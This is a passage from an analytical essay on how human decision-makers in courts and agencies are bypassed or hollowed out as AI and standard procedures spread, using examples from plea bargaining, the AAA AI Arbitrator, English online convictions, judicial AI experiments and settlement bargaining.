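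A union might work in this example. Suppose it negotiates a one-year sentence for each of the 100 defendants. They serve 100 years in total instead of 500, and even the ten at the top of the list serve one year instead of five. The prosecutor gets slightly more than the 80 years she could expect from ten trials. But the deal is hard to reach, because if the talks fail, the ten people at the top go to trial and can expect eight years each. The other defendants can't compensate them the way a labor union pays strikers from a fund, since nobody can serve part of another person's sentence. The prosecutor can also break the union early by offering those ten people two years each.

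If defendants successfully organized a mass refusal to plead guilty, the result could be a harsher law. In a 2012 *New York Times* article, the legal scholar Michelle Alexander thought politicians could realistically respond only by bringing far fewer criminal cases or cutting back the constitutional right to trial. Legislators could also raise sentences for defendants convicted at trial or, more mildly, pay for more courtrooms. Congress probably wouldn't just accept the delay, since the number of trials would multiply if even one federal defendant in ten demanded one.

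Crespo's proposal has largely not been tried on a scale that would test it, so it wouldn't necessarily fail. But people who are in jail, don't know each other and need a decision within weeks would face serious practical obstacles. Benefit claimants or litigants who wanted to preserve human hearings would face some of the same obstacles, but they would risk much less by holding out, and advocacy groups could organize them openly.

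### A queue for a human hearing

The same kind of reasoning can apply to a choice between software and a person. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that some people care more than others about having a human hear their case.

An agency receives 100 claims a month. Software can decide any claim immediately, but a claimant may wait for a human official instead. The values claimants place on a human hearing are spread evenly from $0 to $500, and each month of waiting costs them $20. A claimant therefore chooses the human only if the hearing is worth more to her than the wait costs.

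| Wait for a hearing | Cost of waiting | Share choosing the human | Value of having the option, averaged over all claimants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | $200 | 60% | $90 |
| 15 months | $300 | 40% | $40 |
| 20 months | $400 | 20% | $10 |
| 25 months | $500 | None | $0 |

If the agency can hold 60 hearings a month, the wait settles at ten months. If the wait were shorter, more than 60 people a month would join the queue and it would grow, while if the wait were longer, fewer than 60 would join and the queue would shrink.

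Suppose staff illness pushes the wait up to 15 months, so that only 40 claimants a month ask for a human. If the agency goes back to holding 60 hearings a month when staff recover, it works through the backlog, the wait falls to ten months, and more claimants ask for a human again. If it cuts capacity to 40 because only 40 people are asking, the wait stays at 15 months even after staff recover.

The decline becomes self-reinforcing if the agency plans by extending the trend. Requests fell from 60 to 40, so it budgets for 20 hearings next year. The wait then rises to 20 months, and requests fall to 20. The forecast seems to have been right, so the next budget provides for no hearings. Every claimant has chosen sensibly, and the agency can cite falling demand to justify each cut, but the option's value to the average claimant has dropped from $90 to nothing.

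In plea bargaining, defendants' individual choices are enough to produce the bad result, because each guilty plea frees court time for a trial that the prosecutor can threaten the next defendant with. But a claimant who accepts the software's decision leaves the queue, which shortens the wait for the others. Her choice harms them only if the agency responds by cutting hearings, so a rule protecting the number of hearings would stop the spiral in the example.

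The queue also limits how far the lesson of the Connecticut courts applies to AI. Extra judicial time didn't bring trials back there, probably because the main deterrent was the heavier sentence after trial, which a shorter wait didn't change. If claimants choose software mainly to avoid delay, hiring more officials should bring some of them back to human hearings. If the agency charges a fee for a human hearing, or offers more money to those who accept the software's decision, shorter waits will help much less.

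### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

Two systems let people opt out of some of the human work usually involved in deciding a case, so they can show what real parties choose. The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body that administers disputes outside the courts, released the AI Arbitrator in November 2025. Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025) calls it the first such tool that a major arbitration institution has used to decide the outcome of certain cases.

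Suppose a builder says a developer owes it money for extra work, and both agree to use the tool. They submit written arguments and documents, and no witnesses testify. The software summarizes each side's claims, and the parties correct any mistakes in the summaries. The software then analyzes the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the analysis, changes the draft if necessary, and issues the final decision. AAA's *AI Arbitrator* explains that the parties never see the software's analysis or draft. They therefore can't tell how much the arbitrator changed.

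The AAA advertises that its AI arbitrator costs 35 to 45% less than ordinary documents-only arbitration and delivers results 20 to 25% sooner, but uptake was very slow. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not produced its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides had to agree to use it, either in the original contract or after the dispute began. The article quotes the same savings, so they were probably projections at that point. Also in March, Simson's *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* (2026) found lawyers interested in the tool but reluctant to be the first to use it.

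The AAA has since extended the tool from construction to other commercial disputes. Its page mentions early results but doesn't give the number of awards. Even several hundred would be a tiny fraction of the 580,000 cases that AAA's *The World’s Leading Provider of Dispute Solutions* says were filed in 2025, although many of those would not be suitable for a tool that handles two-party disputes without witnesses.

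The need for both sides to agree probably matters more than distrust of AI. A slower process may suit the developer if it owes the builder money. A defendant who pleads guilty only has to agree with the prosecutor, who usually wants a plea too. Here, the two sides often want opposite things, so what leads one to accept leads the other to refuse. The benefit is also modest. In the queue example, cutting a ten-month wait by 25% would save a claimant $50, and only a tenth of claimants value a human hearing at less than that. If two parties had to agree and their preferences were unrelated, both would accept in about one case in 100. Savings in fees would raise that figure, as would having a human still sign the award.

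Contracts could make consent easier to get. A large developer could put the AI Arbitrator into its standard terms, and a small builder who needed the job would sign them before any dispute existed. The builder would have agreed voluntarily, but when it had little reason to think about who would decide a future case. Quinn Emanuel raises the opposite possibility, that parties will start requiring a human arbitrator in their contracts. If either kind of clause spreads, use of the AI Arbitrator will depend on who drafts the contracts, not on how the parties feel about AI when a dispute arises.

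The AAA has also released a Resolution Simulator, which gives a non-binding prediction of the outcome from one side's documents. It may have a larger effect than the AI arbitrator because one side can use it without the other's agreement. If a builder sees a poor forecast and settles, no arbitrator, human or AI, decides the case.

### Automatic online conviction in England

England's version removes the human decision-maker more completely, although it uses fixed penalties and no AI. The *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* created a procedure in which a defendant pleads guilty online and agrees to a conviction and a standard penalty. His acceptance is enough to convict him, and no magistrate looks at the case.

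The procedure covers only minor offenses that can't lead to prison, and only adults and organizations may use it. The government must also name each offense in regulations that both Houses of Parliament approve. Parliament inserted the rules into the *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*, which shows that this power has been in force since November 7, 2023.

A month later, the government proposed the first three offenses: traveling by train without a valid ticket, traveling by tram without one, and fishing without a rod license. According to the Ministry of Justice, a train passenger would have paid a £66 fine, a £26.40 surcharge, up to £10 in compensation, and the prosecution's costs. The prosecutor, not a court, would have set the costs and the exact compensation.

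The consent is broader than a guilty plea. A defendant who uses the procedure can't put forward mitigating circumstances and loses the ordinary right of appeal to the Crown Court. The Act also treats an online acceptance made in his name as his own, so someone else could in principle accept the conviction. In return he gets some protection that American plea bargains lack. The plan included a short cooling-off period. A magistrates' court can also set aside an unjust conviction, and only a panel of more than one magistrate can refuse to do so, after giving both sides a chance to speak.

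UK Parliament's *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction and Standard Statutory Penalty)* (2023) records that the government withdrew the draft regulations on January 23, 2024, but gives no reason. No replacement appears to have followed. Nobody can use the procedure without a named offense, so its uptake appears to be zero. Because defendants never had the choice, this doesn't mean that they rejected it.

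The plan still shows how an opt-in might grow. In its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*, the Ministry of Justice calls the option entirely voluntary and promises to publish how many defendants took it and to hold a review within two years "with a view to expanding the number of offences". The government expected to lose £168,000 in income at first and to make savings as it added offenses, so the financial case for the scheme depended on expansion.

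Opponents had predicted this. Alex Cunningham, speaking for the opposition in Hansard's *Judicial Review and Courts Bill (Sixth sitting) Debate* (2021), warned that the bill would establish the principle of automating the handling of all minor offenses of this kind, and asked for an independent review. Fair Trials (2022), a campaign group, argued that the effect on defendants' rights should outweigh savings and convenience. Most respondents to the government's consultation had agreed with the idea, but 20% had disagreed, some because no judge would be involved.

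England already has a much larger system that relies on people doing nothing. Under the Single Justice Procedure, one magistrate decides a minor case in private, from the papers. Defendants can ask for a hearing in open court, but if they don't reply, the case goes ahead without one. The procedure handled 780,383 prosecutions in 2024, two-thirds of all magistrates' court cases, according to New Law Journal's *Single Justice Procedure labelled secretive and unfair* (2025).

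A magistrate remains responsible for each of these decisions, but that didn't prevent mass error. Train companies had used the procedure for a fare offense it didn't legally cover, and the rail regulator ORR's *Annex B timeline* records that courts quashed just over 59,000 convictions from August 2024 onward. An automatic system with the same legal mistake in it would have done no better, but anyone defending the magistrate as a safeguard has to explain why so many of those cases got through.

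The contrast in numbers is a problem for premise 3 as a forecast about AI. The AI Arbitrator required two parties to agree and attracted almost nobody in its first months, while a procedure that needs no answer handles most of England's criminal prosecutions. The cases differ in many other ways, including the stakes and who brings them, so this isn't a clean comparison of opting in with opting out. But it suggests that people could lose human hearings mainly because an institution made the cheaper route the default, and that few would ever weigh a hearing against the wait for one.

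## Human decision-makers who stay in place but decide less

A human magistrate was responsible for every one of the roughly 59,000 English fare convictions that courts later quashed, so counting the cases that magistrates handled would not have revealed a problem.

Juries lost their role because most cases now bypass them. Jurors who do hear a case still decide it, and in 2025 they acquitted almost one in five of the federal gun defendants they tried. In hollowing out, by contrast, a benefits officer might still receive every claim and sign every decision while software determines nearly all the results.

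An institution may prefer hollowing out to bypass. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) notes that people regard decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges. A court therefore has a reason to keep a judge's name on a ruling that software wrote. Hollowing out is also harder to detect. Galanter could document the decline of trials from published statistics. If judges signed drafts unread, the same statistics would stay level or even improve, since a judge who only signs can close more cases. The losing party wouldn't have waived any right and might never learn that the judge hadn't read the draft.

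An official who agrees with the software may still be exercising judgment, since she may have read the file and found that the software's draft was right. Her judgment still matters if she would have reached a different result had the evidence called for one. Nobody can observe what she would have done, so researchers rely on indirect tests, all of which can mislead.

### Testing whether the human still decides

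The simplest test is to count overrides, the cases in which the official rejects the software's answer. Suppose software drafts decisions to grant or refuse 1,000 claims, and 100 of the drafts are wrong. The table compares three hypothetical officials.

| | Reads every file | Overrides at random | Signs everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts overridden | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Wrong drafts corrected | 80 | 10 | 0 |
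| Correct drafts spoiled | 20 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 40 | 180 | 100 |

The first two officials have the same override rate, but one removes most of the errors and the other nearly doubles them. A low rate is also ambiguous. If the software improved until only ten drafts in 1,000 were wrong, a perfectly attentive official would override 1% of all drafts, and to an outside observer she would look much like the official who signs everything. Interpreting an override rate therefore requires knowing at least how many drafts were wrong.

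The time an official spends on a case is most informative when it is very short. An official who spends one minute on a 50-page file can't have read it. Longer times are harder to interpret, because good software can legitimately save time by pointing to the page that matters, and a slow official may be struggling with the computer.

Another test compares officials with each other. Where a court assigns cases at random, judges who decide for themselves will usually differ somewhat in how often they grant a request. If those differences disappear after the court introduces drafting software, the judges may have stopped deciding. But the software may also have reminded them all of the same rule, and some of the old differences may have been arbitrary, so losing them could be an improvement.

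The most direct approach is to show officials the software's advice in some cases and withhold it in others, or to insert known errors and see who catches them. Planting errors in live cases would put people at risk, so that method suits closed files and training exercises better.

Katz and Zamir (2026) suggest a further marker. In six experiments comprising about 50,000 decisions, they compared three language models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, on cases where a legal rule conflicted with a just result. The people balanced the two, while models instructed to follow the law largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning. If judges began to sign AI drafts unread, their rulings in such cases might come to resemble the models' decisions. The marker would need regular updating, because Katz and Zamir tested models from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones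 may behave differently.

### Judges often ignored risk scores

The usual worry about a human in the loop is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labeled as AI-generated. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably.

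The best evidence from real courts concerns older tools, and it shows that judges often disagree with them. One such tool, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to score a newly arrested person's risk of missing court or committing another crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation to release the person without payment or to impose a stricter condition, such as cash bail, a sum the person must deposit to go free.

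Researchers tested it in Dane County, Wisconsin, where staff numbered each case as it arrived. If the last digit was even, the judge received a printout of the scores and the recommendation, which the judge could accept, modify or ignore (*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). If the digit was odd, the judge decided without the printout. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defense lawyer about the person's job and family.

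*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial across four Utah counties. Judges there made the first bail decision without a hearing, based on a file that held the charges, a paragraph or two from the police, and whatever criminal history the judge looked up. One might expect them to rely heavily on a recommendation in those circumstances.

| | Dane County, Wisconsin | Four Utah counties |
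|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,891 | 9,855 |
| Judge differed from the tool, advice withheld | 30% | 58% |
| Judge differed from the tool, advice shown | 24% | 52% |
| Usual direction of disagreement | Tool harsher | Judge harsher |

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the Wisconsin figures, which are based on interim data. Showing judges the tool's advice raised agreement with it by about six percentage points in both Wisconsin and Utah, though the tool was harsher than the judges in one state and more lenient in the other. The judges still used their own judgment. In 46% of all Utah cases where judges saw the advice, they set cash bail even though the tool had recommended release.

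Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the tool didn't improve the accuracy of judges' bail decisions, measured by whether the person later missed court or was arrested again. Following the tool alone would have led to worse decisions than the judges made, mainly because more people would have had to post bail unnecessarily. On that evidence, the Wisconsin judges had good reason to override it. *Man and machine* similarly concludes that such tools have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

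An official can keep real power and still use it badly. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of AI in Brazilian, Chinese and American courts, cites a study by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac of risk scores in sentencing. The scores neither improved public safety nor reduced incarceration, partly because judges departed from them. Judges were also more likely to follow a recommendation of leniency for White defendants than for Black defendants. So even where high override rates show that judges are still deciding, the people being judged may not benefit.

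Judges may not treat language models the way they treated these scores, for several reasons. The scores are fairly weak predictors. Researchers often measure such tools by how often they rank a person who goes on to fail above one who does not, and chance alone would give 50%. *Man and machine* cites a review of six pretrial tools that scored between 64% and 73%. Most of them are simple statistical formulas, not modern machine learning, so a judge who distrusts them may well be right.

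A judge can easily ignore a score, because they have to write the order anyway. A draft ruling already contains the order and the reasons, so a judge who disagrees must replace them. The experiment with 2,784 people suggests that this extra work would lead judges to correct fewer drafts.

An experiment may also understate a tool's effect once it is used in every case. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges whose response to a tool depends on how they are given it. If judges follow a tool more when they see it in more cases, an experiment that shows it in half of them will underestimate its effect in a full rollout. This is a simulation, so it shows only that the problem could arise.

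### A review that was already hollow

Debt cases in Los Angeles County are an example of hollowing out that AI did not cause. When a company sues someone over an unpaid debt and gets no answer, it can ask for a default judgment, which lets it collect without a trial. Only 6% of defendants in the county's debt cases respond. A 2014 California law therefore requires the court to check the company's papers to confirm, for example, that the company owns the debt and sued in time.

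Staff at the Los Angeles court review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, estimate that staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each, checking more than a dozen requirements in a file that averages 55 pages. Trained law students hired for the study needed 14 minutes to do the same job carefully.

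The court granted all 92 requests for judgment in a random sample. Worledge and colleagues checked the files independently and found that six had defects that should have prevented judgment altogether, so the lack of rejections can't be explained by every request being valid. Human reviewers were in place and had full authority, but they rejected none of those six.

The researchers then built an assistant on a language model. The assistant marks whether the file meets each requirement and highlights the passages it relied on, so that the reviewer can check. The researchers trained 66 law students, randomly gave some of them the assistant, and had each student review 12 cases. The students with the assistant were correct about 5 percentage points more often on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time.

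The assistant helped most with errors in the amount of money claimed. Where the company had asked for more than it was entitled to, assisted students caught 17 of 18 instances and unassisted students caught 11. For defects that should have ended the case, assisted students caught nine of 11 and unassisted students caught eight. On most requirements, assisted students were also slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, which suggests that they were not just copying it. They caught most of its mistakes, but on most requirements they accepted a few wrong answers where unassisted students had got it right.

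This is good evidence against the idea that AI always leaves people in their roles with less to decide. A reviewer who can jump to the right page may exercise more judgment in four minutes than one who has to search for it. The students had up to ten minutes per case, though, and knew that researchers were studying them. A court could use the time saved to give each attorney more files, and attorneys might then read only the highlighted passages.

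### Pakistan's trial of an AI assistant for judges

The largest experiment on AI in courts so far involved 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan. For *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) worked with the country's judiciary to build an assistant that searches Pakistani statutes and judgments and drafts text. They randomly assigned the judges to three groups. One received the assistant and training in how to use it, another received the assistant and only a general course on law and technology, and the third received the general course alone. The assistant ran on GPT-4, which The Decoder notes was an older kind of model, so current models might have larger effects.

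How much judges used the assistant depended heavily on their training. Over about 40 weeks, judges with targeted training sent more than 200 prompts each on average, while those with the general course sent fewer than 50. Districts where more judges had received the assistant and the training also closed more cases. At the median level of exposure, where about a fifth of judges had received them, the increase was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3%.

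That increase may be too large to credit entirely to the assistant. If the judges who had it produced all the extra output, each closed roughly 30% more cases while using about five prompts a week. Mehmood and colleagues had records for districts, not for individual judges, and only one year of data after the rollout. Something else may have changed in the districts that adopted the assistant early.

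The chat logs show what judges asked for. Nearly 60% of prompts sought an explanation of law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already decided the result and wanted help writing it up. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, such as assessing which decision was right, supplying the reasoning, or writing an order with little guidance. Targeted training shifted judges toward deciding first and asking for the text afterward.

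A fifth of prompts may represent more or less than a fifth of cases, because a judge may send ten prompts about one difficult lawsuit and none about the next 50. A judge may also ask for a decision and then reject it. But the logs show that some judges voluntarily delegated the decision itself, even though the tool's designers wanted to preserve human judgment.

Mehmood and colleagues found no sign that quality suffered. Appeals per 1,000 closed cases fell very slightly. Another language model compared judges' opinions from before and after, without being told which was which. It rated the later opinion better 59% of the time for judges with the assistant and training and 42% for those without it. Two Pakistani lawyers checked a sample of these comparisons. The results are encouraging about the rulings, but they don't show whether a judge saved an hour of typing or signed a good draft unread,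 because a court would see higher output, steady appeals and better prose in either case. It will also take years to learn how often higher courts reverse these rulings.

### What American judges say they do

At a Stanford conference in April 2026, the law professor Harry Surden said that over 60% of federal judges had used AI in their work at least once (Saxena, 2026, *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge*). This matches a survey by Northwestern University researchers, who contacted 502 randomly chosen federal judges in December 2025. The figure describes only the 112 judges who replied.

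LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 61.6% of the 112 judges surveyed used at least one AI tool, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The most common purpose was legal research, at 30%. AI was used by 1.8% to draft orders, opinions or other documents that become part of a case. The same share, about two judges, said they used it to "make decisions", and another 4.5% used it to "inform decisions".

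Taken at face value, these answers mean that very few federal judges were letting AI decide for them by the end of 2025. The true figures could be higher, since a judge who does so has good reason not to admit it in a survey. Judges with strong views about AI may also have been more likely to reply.

Some judges can't say how much AI goes into their own rulings, because law clerks and interns write many of the drafts. One told researchers, "I am not certain whether they use any type of AI." Another described a clerk who, out of curiosity, asked AI to write a memo on a question she had just researched. The memo cited 11 cases, ten of which didn't exist.

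In 2025, federal judges Julien Neals of New Jersey and Henry Wingate of Mississippi each withdrew an opinion that contained invented material. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) reports that an intern and a law clerk had used generative AI and that the judges had missed the errors. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) reports that one of the opinions attributed made-up quotations to the defendants and described motions to dismiss as denied when they had been granted.

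Both judges had signed text without checking it closely, which they could also have done with a careless clerk's draft. These cases were unusual because outsiders could prove it by looking up the citations. As models invent fewer sources, this kind of evidence will become rarer whether or not judges read more carefully.

Ho and Martin give an example of an error that would be much harder to find. They asked an AI agent, software that plans and carries out a task in many steps, to judge whether a federal agency had properly answered public objections to a change in its environmental rules, which had drawn 88,800 comments. In 18 minutes the agent chose search terms, read more than 500,000 words and wrote a memo with quotations and accurate citations. Ho and Martin then inspected its steps and found that it had opened only the top ten results of each search, so it could have missed an important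 objection.

A judge who checked every citation in that memo would find nothing wrong with it. She could reason independently from the evidence in front of her and still have her conclusion shaped by what the software left out. Tracking how often she overrode the software or how long she spent on each case wouldn't reveal this. She would have to examine the searches as well as the answer, or ask someone to repeat the searches differently.

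Some judges have begun to object to their colleagues' use of AI. In February 2026, a federal appeals court took the unusual step of commenting on a trial judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in an election case. The court quoted a senator's warning that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026). Criticizing judges who are open about using AI could lead others to keep quiet about it.

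### Brazil and China

Brazilian courts face far more pressure to rely on drafts. Ferrari and colleagues report that the country had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023 and that each judge closes over 2,000 a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. An eight-hour day leaves less than an hour for each ruling, even without hearings or interim orders. Several courts have built their own drafting tools, including ASSIS in Rio de Janeiro, which drafts decisions for judges from the case file and earlier rulings.

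A Brazilian national rule of March 2025, drafted by a group that included the federal judge Isabela Ferrari, is meant to keep the judgment human. It requires a person to review AI-generated text before it enters a decision, and it bars judges from asking generative AI what they should decide. Drafting tools can conflict with the second requirement. A draft decision has to reach a result, so a judge who doesn't specify one first has in effect asked the software to choose it.

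In China, the pressure on judges to follow AI comes from supervisors. Ferrari and colleagues describe FaXin, a national AI model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024 partly to limit the discretion of ordinary judges. FaXin alerts a supervisor if a judge's decision differs from its recommendation. It also records each action, and the record counts toward the judge's performance review. In some courts, judges who disagree with an AI ruling must explain themselves in writing.

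A Chinese judge can still disagree with the system's advice, but only disagreement has personal drawbacks for the judge. Judges would therefore rarely override the system even if its advice were poor. As in plea bargaining, each judge may conform for sensible reasons within rules that somebody else designed. The effect could compound, because decisions that follow the system's advice become training data for its next version.

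The evidence is thinner for China than for Brazil. Ferrari and colleagues relied on public documents and other scholars' work, and their account of the alerts comes from a forthcoming paper. Official descriptions of such systems may exaggerate their use. Studies of an earlier system in Shanghai found that it had not fully met expectations and that courts used it mostly in simple, high-volume cases.

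### Immunity for a judge accused of delegating everything

A person who suspects that software decided his case has few ways to find out. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in a Nevada family court, believed that Judge Mari Parlade had relied entirely on AI to rule on his motions, and he sued her in federal court. American judges have absolute immunity from such suits for their judicial acts, even malicious ones, so Phillips argued that a ruling made without human thought was not a judicial act.

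The federal court rejected this in August 2026 and dismissed the case permanently. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, quotes the court's reasoning that issuing a ruling is "clearly a normal judicial function". Under that test, immunity depends on the kind of act, regardless of how the judge reached the result. Berman adds that no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI.

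Immunity protects a judge from being sued personally, but a losing party can still appeal the ruling, and the court did not say that judges may let software decide. Courts understandably want to keep the rule, since many disappointed litigants would otherwise accuse the judge of using AI. Yona reports in *No Can Sue* that Phillips may now have to show why the court shouldn't treat him as a vexatious litigant, someone who repeatedly files baseless suits.

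But because immunity ended the suit at the start, nobody had to disclose how the judge reached her decision. An appeal wouldn't normally reveal it either because, as Blass pointed out, appeal judges see the ruling and its reasons but not the work behind them. If a judge did sign everything the software produced, the person affected would probably learn of it only through an obvious mistake.

### A doctor's approval that tapers off

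Authorities could also plan the human's withdrawal. Suppose a state lets software prescribe acne creams to new patients without a doctor's visit. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions only afterward. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

Such a plan would be more honest than permanently requiring a doctor to sign everything, because it wouldn't imply that someone will examine the ten-thousandth prescription as carefully as the first. It would also use the physician's early approvals to test the software. That test would be more likely to reveal common errors than rare ones. If the software made a mistake with one patient in 50, there would be about an 87% chance of at least one mistake among the first 100 patients. If it made a serious mistake with one patient in 1,000, a doctor who reviewed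 the first 500 patients perfectly would still have about a 61% chance of seeing none.

That risk may be acceptable for acne creams, but the same reasoning could extend to benefit claims or bail, where a rare error can mean losing a home or spending months in jail. An agency could point out that its officials almost never override the software and conclude that their approval is a waste of money. It might be right if the officials had read the files and the drafts were good. But the override rate would be just as low if they had stopped reading, and the agency would use it to justify removing them, so hollowing out would have led to a bypass.

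## Whether a rarely used right still shapes outcomes

If expected verdicts still govern the bargains that replace trials, juries have kept their power even though they decide fewer cases. Premise 5 would then be false, and the argument would fail. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel wrote in 1966 that a jury controls more than the case in front of it, because lawyers dispose of many other cases with a jury's likely reaction in mind. *Plea Bargaining Outside the Shadow of Trial* (Bibas, 2004) quotes the passage.

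### Divorce and the shadow of the law

The best-known account of this influence is *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law* (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979), which examines what divorce law does when hardly anyone asks a court to apply it. At the time, probably fewer than 10% of divorcing American couples contested a dispute in court. In Connecticut, the average hearing for an uncontested divorce lasted four minutes.

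They answered that the law gives each spouse "bargaining chips". Suppose the law gave every mother custody and every father two weekends a month. A father who wanted more time would have to offer something in return, such as a larger share of the savings, because the mother would know what a judge would give her. The couple might agree on an arrangement that no judge would order, but a different custody rule would still have led to a different bargain.

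The expected ruling is only one of five factors in this account. The others are what each parent wants, how they negotiate, what it costs to keep fighting, and how uncertain the ruling is, together with how each parent feels about risk. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a reply drawing on interviews with a small sample of divorced people, suggests that the law's effect also depends on how people frame their claims, what their lawyers do, and whom they can ask for information.

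Money claims allow a more direct test, because researchers can compare settlements with awards. In *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025), Klerman and Lee describe their earlier study of New York City cases in which lawyers worked for a share of the winnings. The average settlement was almost identical to the average trial result, counting losses as zero, as one would expect if lawyers priced the likely verdict into each deal. The study covers only one city, but it is good evidence against premise 5 as a general rule, so rare use of a right doesn't by itself show that the decision-maker has lost influence.

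### Why plea bargains depart from expected verdicts

Under the same theory, a plea offer in a criminal case should follow the strength of the evidence. If a conviction would bring ten years and the chance of conviction is 80%, the offer should be a little under eight years. At 70% it should be a little under seven. The prospect of a jury trial would then protect a defendant with a good defense even if no trial took place. Bibas, a former federal prosecutor, gives several reasons why many plea bargains don't work like this.

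- **Detention.** One study found that about four times as many people charged with misdemeanors or lesser felonies went to jail before trial as after conviction. Someone who has already served the likely sentence can plead guilty and go home, while an acquittal months later can't give him the time back. Of 337 misdemeanor pleas counted by a Brooklyn court, 254 came from people in jail.
- **Fixed discounts.** Federal sentencing guidelines took about 35% off the sentence for a guilty plea in serious cases, however strong the evidence. A defendant with a one-in-four chance of acquittal got the same discount as one with no chance.
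- **Lawyers' incentives.** Workload, pay and a wish to avoid trials can all lead a defense lawyer to recommend a plea. Two people facing the same evidence may therefore get different deals.
- **Attitudes to risk.** Overconfident defendants turn down good offers, while cautious ones accept bad ones. Bibas thinks innocent defendants are more cautious on average, which makes them easier to bluff.
- **Poor information.** Most criminal defendants can't question witnesses under oath before trial, as the parties to a civil suit can. A guilty man roughly knows the evidence against him, but an innocent man may not.

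The guideline discount is less rigid than when Bibas wrote, because the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory in 2005. Bibas also doesn't measure how far pleas depart from expected trial results overall, and some of these factors push defendants toward trial. But jail and poor information probably weaken the jury's influence most for people who are innocent or face minor charges, who have much to gain from a jury.

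Bibas also notes that trials influence plea bargains through both the expected verdict and the expected sentence. Juries usually control only the verdict. A defendant who has a 90% chance of conviction and would then serve ten years expects nine years from a trial. If jurors become more skeptical and the chance falls to 80%, he expects eight. If the chance stays at 90% but Congress doubles the sentence, he expects 18. Plea bargains could therefore follow expected trial results closely while depending much more on legislators and prosecutors than on jurors.

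### How a shared forecast settles a lawsuit

Civil parties with good information can still fail to settle if they disagree about who would win. Suppose a supplier sues a customer for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $20,000. The supplier thinks it has a 90% chance of winning. It expects $90,000 minus its costs, so it wants at least $70,000. The customer puts the supplier's chance at 40%. The customer expects to lose $40,000 plus its costs, so it offers at most $60,000. No amount satisfies both, so they go to trial.

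If both then see and believe an AI forecast of 60%, the supplier will accept $40,000 or more and the customer will pay up to $80,000, so they can settle anywhere in that range.

| Supplier's chance, as estimated by supplier and customer | Supplier wants at least | Customer offers at most | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 40% | $70,000 | $60,000 | Trial |
| 75% and 50% | $55,000 | $70,000 | Settlement |
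| 60% and 60% | $40,000 | $80,000 | Settlement |

The middle row shows that the two sides can settle without fully accepting the forecast. Their estimates only need to be within 40 percentage points of each other, because the amount they disagree about is then no larger than the $40,000 they would spend on a trial.

A forecast can affect the settlement even when it is wrong. If juries would actually find for the supplier 80% of the time, a deal halfway between the two limits should be $80,000. With the mistaken forecast it is $60,000, and since no jury hears the case, neither side discovers the error. The jury's influence over the price therefore depends on how accurate the forecast is.

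A party that buys a forecast may also want to hide a bad one. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) models this problem, assuming for simplicity that the AI predicts the result perfectly. A plaintiff who learns she will win shows the forecast to the defendant. If she learns she will lose, she says nothing, but a defendant who knows she bought a forecast can infer the result from her silence. Both sides therefore learn the result, and neither has a reason to go to trial.

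If the two sides start with the same estimate, they settle without buying the forecast. If they disagree, one side buys it, usually the one with the higher trial costs, and they then settle. In the supplier's case the trial costs are equal, so each side would pay up to $20,000 for a perfect forecast but would prefer the other to buy it. Gans does not solve the equal-cost case.

His argument about silence depends on the defendant knowing about the purchase. In practice, a lawyer could run a forecast privately, and if two imperfect tools disagreed, each side could show the forecast it preferred. A 2025 experiment by Benjamin Chen and Anthony Niblett, cited in Stiglitz's *The Predictable Court* (2026), gives some support to the simpler idea that forecasts bring the parties closer together. In the experiment, forecasts of legal outcomes narrowed the gap between people's beliefs.

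### The cases that still reach a verdict

If cases go to trial because the parties disagree, the tried cases will not be typical. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) models this. Each side estimates, with some error, how far the defendant's conduct, such as his driving, was from the legal standard. When the conduct was near the standard, a small error greatly changes the estimated chance of winning. In an illustration by Klerman and Lee, the same difference of opinion produces estimates of 50% and 16% in a close case, but 2.2% and 0.1% in a weak one. The close case is therefore much more likely to go to trial.

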